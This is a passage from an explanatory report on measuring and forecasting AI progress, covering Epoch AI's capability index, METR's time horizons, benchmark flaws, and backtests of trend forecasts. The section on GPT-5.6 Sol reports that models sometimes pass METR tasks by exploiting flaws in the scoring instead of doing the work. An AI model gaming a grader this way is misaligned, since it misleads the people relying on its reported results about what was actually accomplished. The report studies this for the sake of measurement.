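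Faulty questions can make a jump look smaller. If a third of the questions on a test have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 67 percent. In the formula, a perfect model's score approaches 100 percent, so the fit counts the faulty questions as very hard ones and underrates the best models. Leaked questions make recent jumps look larger because they raise the scores of models that trained on them, which are usually the newer ones. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger for GPT-5 or Astra.

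The index still includes SWE-bench Verified. It also includes FrontierMath four times, because Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 each appear in an old and a corrected version. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight, so mathematics may count too much in the scores of models with results on both versions.

Developers can also train for particular tests, or publish only their best results. To limit selective reporting, Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards. Training for the tests is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks cited by at least one big developer with others cited by none. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the cited tests, equivalent to nearly 3 ECI points or two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

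Their result makes a very large distortion unlikely, but the comparison is crude because a developer can train for a test without publishing a score on it, and training for one mathematics test probably helps with the others. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than the makers of closed models. If so, open-weight models are further behind closed ones than the index suggests.

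Safety filters have recently complicated these scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers dealt with Claude Fable 5, which refuses to answer when a filter flags a request. A tester can count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis chose the second option, and Opus 4.8 was used on roughly 8 percent of its tasks. Because the resulting score combines two models, it fairly reflects what a customer gets but is a poor measure of how far Anthropic's research has advanced.

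### Can one number describe a model?

The method assumes that a single capability explains a model's results on every test. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false and tested how much it matters by comparing the formula's predictions with the real scores. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, the predictions explained an average of 81 percent of the variation.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above theirs. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two numbers account for most of the differences between models. One is close to general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness", reflects a profile of strong coding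 but weak vision and mathematics that was typical of Anthropic's models.

Comparing models from one developer reduces this problem, but a developer's strengths and weaknesses change over time. Anthropic's models went from under 10 percent to 88 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 within months, so part of the step from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 reflects improvement in mathematics, previously a weak subject. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a general score of 155 has a mathematics score of 160 because it performs in mathematics like a typical model with a general score of 160.

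The choice of index can also change the ranking. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score, 61. On Epoch AI's index, Sol leads by 5 points, or nearly four months of progress at the recent pace, and the intervals for the two models don't overlap.

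## Measuring a generation by the length of tasks

For readers who don't follow the ECI, METR's time horizon is easier to understand than a 17-point gain on that index because it is stated in human working time. The method worked well until 2026, when METR's longest tasks were no longer long enough to measure the best models. Critics also dispute how much the results reflect ordinary work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

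Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

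The measurement has four steps:

1. People do the tasks against the clock. For the longer tasks, METR used professionals with about five years' experience and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits figures differing by multiples. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times. Software scores the attempts, and METR converts every score to a pass or a fail.
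3. METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. The same curve also gives an 80 percent horizon.

The curve has nearly the same formula as the one behind the ECI, except that METR takes a task's difficulty from human working time instead of inferring it from the models' scores:

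chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. On a 60-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and the chance is 50 percent. On a 12-minute task, ln 60 − ln 12 is 1.61, which gives a chance of 80 percent. On a five-hour task it is 20 percent. The model's 80 percent horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

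They also estimated that the leading models' 50 percent horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. Because of this steady doubling, forecasters describe a generation by how many times the horizon multiplies or doubles. For example, a 32-fold increase is five doublings.

A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes, or fail at it, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against this common misreading. The horizon also covers only the kinds of task METR tests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple problems in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics don't fit the pattern, although it says the clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real.

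### The GPT jumps on two sets of tasks

Epoch AI's multiples for the two GPT jumps, 36x and 25x, come from METR's first set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second set, Time Horizon 1.1, and retested some of the models. The last column of the table shows the number of doublings in the later jump divided by the number in the earlier one.

| Tasks | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Generations |
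|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 9 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 36x (5.2 doublings) | 25x (4.6 doublings) | 0.9 |
| Second set | not retested | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 23x (4.5 doublings) | 61x (5.9 doublings) | 1.3 |

METR didn't run GPT-3 on the new tasks, so the 23x figure combines GPT-3's old value with GPT-4's new one. Switching to the new tasks made GPT-5 the larger of the two steps, although neither model had changed.

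The main cause was the choice of tasks. METR added 73, removed 15, and changed the definition or the estimated length of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

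METR also switched to different testing software, which it says had a relatively small effect overall. The effect on individual models could be larger. GPT-4o's horizon on identical tasks was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new.

Both new values lie within METR's earlier confidence intervals, which were wide. Even on the second set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon could be anywhere from 117 to 480 minutes. Some of this error cancels out when models are compared, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the overall trend more than any single value. But less of the error probably cancels out between models as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks of several hours. The revision moved these two horizons in opposite directions.

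METR later corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' values, and the correction lowered them by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). Even if GPT-5 lost the full 20 percent and GPT-4 lost nothing, the jump would still be 49x.

The measurement of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has its own problems. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3, so METR tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent. METR also timed very short tasks differently, having its own staff do them in a program that excluded the time spent reading general instructions. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the outside professionals spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of GPT-4's five minutes is overhead of this kind, consistent timing would cut the 36x to about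 18x and make the jump to GPT-5 correspondingly larger.

GPT-4's horizon is also hard to measure and interpret. The first set has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, so METR had little data just below GPT-4's level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises slowly with length in that range, a small improvement in a model produces a large increase in its horizon.

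Despite all this, the two sets agree that each jump was roughly four to six doublings. They can't show which one was bigger.

### A jump at 50 percent can vanish at 80 percent

A model can make a large advance at one success rate and almost none at another. On the first set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at the time. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes this as about the same as that of older models. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a β of about 0.6, lower than in the example above, so its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

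In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar. He argues that reliability has been the central problem with generative AI, and that the usual version of METR's graph doesn't measure it. He is right that a program that fails half the time is of limited use without someone to check it. But METR can't simply raise the bar to 95 or 99 percent, because it would need many more tasks to measure such high success rates reliably. A few faulty tasks, which even a perfect model would fail, would also distort the results more at those levels.

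The choice between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has usually mattered less across a whole generation than it did for Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50 percent horizon and 204 days for the 80 percent horizon. Anyone measuring the step between two consecutive releases should report both horizons.

### When the long tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its limit lay. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than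 half of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new task set as "nearly saturated". That spring, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. METR excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours from its trend lines.

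One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts eight doublings from the release of GPT-4 until "the benchmark ran out". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version in August, and there appears to be no published horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the missing horizon from the ECI. At 5 points per doubling, Astra's 17-point gain over GPT-5 would be 3.4 doublings, which implies a horizon of about 38 hours. But this estimate is only the ECI score in different units, and METR has too few tasks of that length to check it.

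Marcus's objection suggests that the 80 percent horizon would be a better way to continue the series. Mythos Preview's was only about four hours, so METR's longer tasks can still measure improvements at that success rate. This would work for a while, but perhaps not for a whole generation, because a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would raise the 80 percent horizon to about ten days of round-the-clock human work.

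*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for new tasks lasting from 16 hours to 5 days. It also criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, and credits those tools with much of the practical improvement in 2025. If that is right, METR's results miss part of what users gained.

Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a much longer task. *The twilight of the chatbots*, from One Useful Thing, reports that the model worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. In a later post, the newsletter's author wrote that other studies suggest AI can do "17 weeks of work, or more", apparently based on the top of that range. One success doesn't establish a 50 percent horizon, and the high estimate is about three doublings above the low one.

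METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that doesn't need a large set of long tasks. It is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement, with the AI cheaper below that budget and the person cheaper above it. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each one percent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1 percent. The measure may be useful for later models, but it can't express the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 as a multiple if GPT-5 starts at zero.

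### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, so METR has to decide how to count those attempts. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on that choice. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest value, counting it as success gives the highest, and leaving those attempts out would give a value in between. The table compares the three values with GPT-5's 214 minutes and treats the 61x jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as one generation.

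| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | Multiple of GPT-5 | Doublings | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3.2x | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 71 hours | 20x | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| over 270 hours | over 76x | over 6.2 | over 1 |

The longest task in METR's original set takes about 30 hours, so the two larger values probably come from extending the curve beyond any task the model attempted. A few passes or failures on the longest tasks can then change the estimate by days.

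Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice for someone who needs the work done. It may still underrate the model, which might have been able to complete the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated doesn't solve this, because a model is probably more likely to cheat on tasks it finds difficult, so the remaining tasks would be easier. METR could fix the scoring and rerun the tasks, but that takes time, and a stronger model may find a new flaw.

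### Are the test tasks like real work?

METR's tasks are easier to specify and check than most jobs. Software scores all of them, mistakes rarely do much harm, and nothing changes in the background while the model works. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a review of the METR paper, argues that what matters most in a month-long task is whether the model can test its answer automatically.

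Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and thinks METR should have considered making that its main result.

For counting generations, the length of a model's horizon matters less than the trend. If messiness cuts every model's horizon to a tenth, GPT-4's falls to 21 seconds and GPT-5's to 21 minutes, but the jump between them is still 61x. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest. However, the messier tasks still had automatic scoring, so they were only somewhat closer to real work.

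### Naam's evidence from inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a writer, made a stronger version of the objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). He used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer. By his estimate, the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

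Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap would affect the count of generations, because it doesn't cancel out of a ratio. Google published data for only one period, so this part of the argument depends on OpenAI's data alone.

OpenAI released its data in two 2026 reports with the main title *Research acceleration*. For the September report, an AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long a person would need for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The November update gives the success rates in the first two rows below, for tasks that agents completed on their own. The other rows are rough estimates made with METR's formula, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

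| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3x |

At an 80 percent success rate, the calculated real-work horizon barely changes in seven months, which supports Naam. At 50 percent, it doubles about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend of seven months but slower than the 89 days METR measured for models since 2024.

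The 50 percent figures are more trustworthy because they are closer to the lengths of the tasks in the data. The 80 percent figures require extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter. Their close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes adjustments that this calculation omits.

### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap probably comes from measuring different people's time. METR asked outside professionals and its own maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's software. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outsider 81 minutes. The AI models' results matched what METR would expect from the outsiders' times.

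OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, adjusting for METR's ratio would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times faster but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain. He is right that a gap remains, though it may be small. Part of the 33-fold gap also comes from using the ECI to project horizons that METR hasn't measured.

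This can't explain why the gap would grow, but a change in the tasks could. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and the September report says they increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level work. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, success rates would understate the models' improvement. They could also overstate it, if researchers learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase in success.

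Success rates vary widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. A larger share of monitoring tasks would raise the average success rate even if the models stayed the same.

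OpenAI's standard is also stricter than METR's in one respect. Nobody interrupts a model during METR's tests. Under OpenAI's standard, a task no longer counts as one the agent completed alone if a researcher steps in, even if only to save time or because they changed their mind.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because the result depends heavily on the success rate and on which tasks researchers delegate. METR's study at Anthropic found progress at about twice the earlier pace. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

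OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March 2026, having people who know the code time them, and running each new model on the same sample. The jump between two models would then reflect only the models, measured on work that someone needed done.

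## Projecting the next jump from the trend

Forecasters can project the next jump by extending the trend in past ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for this than METR's time horizon because its scores still cover the newest models. In August 2025, a straight line from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 would have put the frontier at about 168 by the release of GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, and Astra scored 167. But in April 2024, a line from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo would have missed GPT-5's score by 21 points, almost as much as the whole jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

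### Fitting a line to the record-setters

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* works through most of the procedure:

1. Choose the series and the window. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index when they came out.
2. Fit a straight line to the records, with the slope and height that make the squared misses as small as possible.
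3. Fit a line with one bend and check whether it does better. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.
4. Extend the last stretch of the line to the date of interest, and add an interval that widens with distance.

A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one because it has two more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI so compared the two lines on AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower is better on both, and the bent line scored 43.6 against the straight line's 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Epoch AI then refitted both lines to 2,000 random resamples of the records, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90 percent of them. Its 90 percent intervals for the slopes were 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after. The date of the bend was much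 less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but not that it changed suddenly, because Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that steepens over time. Such a curve might fit just as well, and it would project higher scores.

False alarms are another risk. Ho and colleagues ran a similar bend detector on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, so they recommend it only for flagging possible changes that need more evidence. When they simulated a real doubling of the pace, the detector usually needed two to three months of data to find it. Adjusting a forecast to every new bend will sometimes mean following noise, but a forecaster who waits for certainty will project the old pace for too long after a real change.

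For the interval in step 4, the usual formula is

half-width = k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² ÷ S)

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is the number of points, t is the date of the forecast and t̄ is the average date of the points. S is the sum of the squared distances between each point's date and t̄. For a 90 percent interval and nine points, k is about 1.9. The last term makes the interval widen as t moves away from the data.

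Nine models set records from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5. A line fitted to all nine rises 17 points a year, with s at 1.5 points. It gives an interval of 165 to 174 for the day of Astra's release.

### A backtest on GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what a forecaster could have known at the time. The table shows backtests for two dates, each with a short and a long window. The short-window forecasts use only the first and last scores, while the long-window forecasts use a line fitted to every record. All the scores except Astra's come from Epoch AI's December 2025 table.

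| Forecast | Window starts | Points per year | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2024 to August 2025 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1.4 | 129 | 150 |
| From April 2024 to August 2025 | December 2021 | 8.2 | 140 | 150 |
| From August 2025 to September 2026 | April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 17.1 | 168 | 167 |
| From August 2025 to September 2026 | December 2021 | 10.6 | 158 | 167 |

The longer window halves the forecast error in the first test, but in the second it replaces a nearly perfect forecast with one that is 9 points too low, so neither length is better in general. A projection works if the pace inside the window continues, which the forecaster can't check in advance.

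The third row also benefits from hindsight. Its window starts in April 2024 because Epoch AI later found the bend there, using data up to December 2025. A forecaster in August 2025 could reasonably have chosen the long window, although Kwa and colleagues at METR had already pointed to a possible speed-up in 2024. Still, the good result for Astra is probably not just luck. The same line gives 155 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and scored 154, and 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released in April 2026 and scored 161 in a mid-2026 table from Epoch AI.

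The first two rows aren't a pure backtest either, because the index didn't exist in April 2024 and the older models' scores depend partly on later results.

A line through two points depends heavily on both of them. If the first score is wrong by some amount, the projection is wrong in the opposite direction by

error in projection = error in first score × (years ahead ÷ years in window)

In December 2025, Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 Turbo's score ran from 117 to 130. If the true score were ten points lower than the estimate, the projection for Astra would rise by eight points.

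The projection also depends on the starting model. Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132 about six weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, and a line from that record to GPT-5's score gives 166 for Astra's release. Starting from o1 gives 163, and starting from o3 gives 161. Fitting a line to all the records makes the projection less sensitive to any one score, but the forecaster still has to choose which period to cover.

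### The frontier on a date and the next release

The trend line estimates the best score that any developer will have reached by a given date. The size of the jump to the next named model is a separate question, because the developer decides when to release it and what to call it:

jump = pace × years between the models + change in lead

A model's lead is its distance above the trend line when it comes out, and a model below the line has a negative lead.

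The size of the jump to GPT-7 depends mainly on when OpenAI uses that name, which is hard to predict. Since GPT-2, OpenAI's whole-number GPT models have come out between 13 and 34 months apart. At 15.5 points a year, a 13-month gap gives a jump of 17 points, or 0.7 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a 34-month gap gives 44 points, or 1.8 times that jump. Uncertainty about the pace matters less, since Epoch AI's range of 13 to 18 points a year gives jumps of 14 to 20 points over 13 months.

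A new model can also score well below the record. GPT-4.5 scored 137 in February 2025, when o1 had already reached 142. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored four points lower, equal to about three months of progress.

A forecast error of a few points is small compared with the gain over a whole generation, but it can be larger than the gain from one record to the next. GPT-5 beat the previous record, set by o3-pro two months earlier, by little more than a point. The Decoder reports that a model stays at the top for a median of seven weeks, and the trend rises by only about two points in that time. A forecaster can therefore predict the frontier accurately without knowing whether a particular release will set a record.

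### Published backtests

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for predicting benchmark scores. They divided 38 models with results on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second group's scores, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third's, and so on.

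Each method started from either training compute or release date. The two simplest predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The others first predicted a general capability score with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score. The general score was either PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

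| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used only the release date and a general score, which is convenient because developers publish release dates but often keep compute secret. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months, when the frontier moves just two or three index points. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

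They also used the Elo method to make real forecasts. For January 2026, they expected models to solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified with simple test software and 87 percent with the best available. GPT-5 had already scored at least 65 percent by August 2025, so the lower forecast was too cautious. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from before reasoning models. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

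Older tests of how well performance can be predicted are now mainly of historical interest. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used training compute to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models and reports that simpler benchmarks precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. Pimpale and colleagues point out that this approach needs some benchmark results from a new model family before it can predict the family's other results. It can therefore estimate missing scores for a released model, but not the scores of a family that nobody has tested.

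Ho and colleagues published a backtest in December 2025 that is closer to the one above. They fitted a line to frontier models up to the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and compared it with the following year's models. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst possible for a forecast, yet the line was only slightly too low. It did much better than the forecast of 129 in the first row of the backtest table, probably because of the period it was fitted to. Their slope before the 2024 bend equals about 8 index points a year, compared with 1.4 from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

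The paper's forecast assumes constant progress of 0.55 of its own units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives an ECI score of 164 for September 2026. The top of the interval gives 167, which matches Astra's actual score.

The forecast for October 2028 is a gain equal to about two jumps from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The trend's slope is uncertain by only about a fifth either way, but the interval for the time horizon spans more than a factor of ten because the horizon grows exponentially with the capability score. The same prediction therefore looks much less certain when reported only as a time horizon than when reported as a capability score.

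### How fast do forecasts go wrong?

The interval formula for a straight line assumes that progress always returns to the line. If a breakthrough lifts the frontier above the line, progress might instead continue from the new level.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this second idea on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In their model, each year's change is a steady average plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond placed themselves at each possible date in the past, estimated the average from the latest five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In the basic version of their model, the expected error is

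average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The first τ comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the average pace. With five past changes, a three-year forecast has twice the typical error of a one-year forecast. The basic model did surprisingly well, and a version in which good years tend to follow good years matched the errors better.

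The same model can be applied roughly to AI. From the end of 2021 to the end of 2025, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10, 7, 16 and 12 points in successive years, an average of 11. K is about 4. The table compares the resulting 90 percent intervals with those for the line from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.

| Years ahead | Straight line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5 points | ±10 points |
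| 2 | ±6 points | ±16 points |
| 3 | ±8 points | ±21 points |

Three years ahead, the random walk forecast could be off by almost the full jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in either direction. The interval widths are uncertain because they are based on only four yearly changes. But the straight-line intervals are probably too narrow, because they leave out the chance of another bend like the one in 2024. Starting from the end of 2025, the random walk forecast for Astra's release is 162, give or take 8 points. This central forecast is less accurate than that of the line from April 2024, but the actual score is within the interval.

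Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. For each extra 10 percentage points of yearly improvement, measured in logarithms, the typical yearly shock grew by about 7.6 percentage points. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied. If the relationship held at that rate, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the horizon by about 2.5. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but it is another reason to expect large errors in AI forecasts.

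Forecasting from an input other than time may not improve accuracy much. *Wright's law* predicts costs from cumulative production, whereas the general form of Moore's law predicts them from time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's prediction is far off, the other's is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Two AI forecasts, one based on dates and one on training compute, may likewise agree and both be wrong.

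The analogy has limits. Farmer and Lafond used costs in money, often covering 15 or 20 years, while the AI index has a shorter history and a changing mix of tests. Their data had a milder version of the second problem, because television sets improved in quality as well as price. They also left out 13 technologies without a clear record of improvement, so their results apply to technologies that were already getting cheaper. Their finding that errors grow the further ahead one forecasts probably applies to AI better than the exact widths of their error ranges do.

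### Surprises measured in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for much larger breaks in 37 historical trends. It measures a surprise by how many years of earlier progress it was worth:

size in years = distance above the old trend ÷ yearly progress on the old trend

Grace (2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts (2015) explains that the researchers chose trends they thought might contain large breaks, so the frequency of breaks in their sample is only a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

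The size of a surprise also depends on the trend a forecaster expected. The Great Eastern, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* puts it only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which speeds up more sharply.

The backtest on GPT-5 has the same problem. GPT-5 was more than 15 years ahead of the trend line from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, but 1.2 years ahead of the line from December 2021. Neither figure is evidence of a sudden break of the kind AI Impacts looked for, because the progress came through several models over 16 months.

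Single releases have produced much smaller surprises. The largest step between consecutive records in Epoch AI's table, to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, was just under 9 points. That is about a year of progress at the pace before the trend steepened in 2024, and the scores from that period are very uncertain. At the later pace of 15.5 points a year, a ten-year surprise would be a jump of about 155 points, more than six times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The historical cases suggest that such a jump is unlikely, but they are of little use for predicting the one- or two-year surprises that determine whether the next generation arrives early or late.

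## How forecasts of the next models have turned out

Several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress in advance and scored them later, which avoids the problem that anyone running a backtest already knows what happened. Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, by a wide margin in 2022 and a narrower one in 2025. AI 2027, the best-known detailed scenario, predicted more progress than occurred.

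### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

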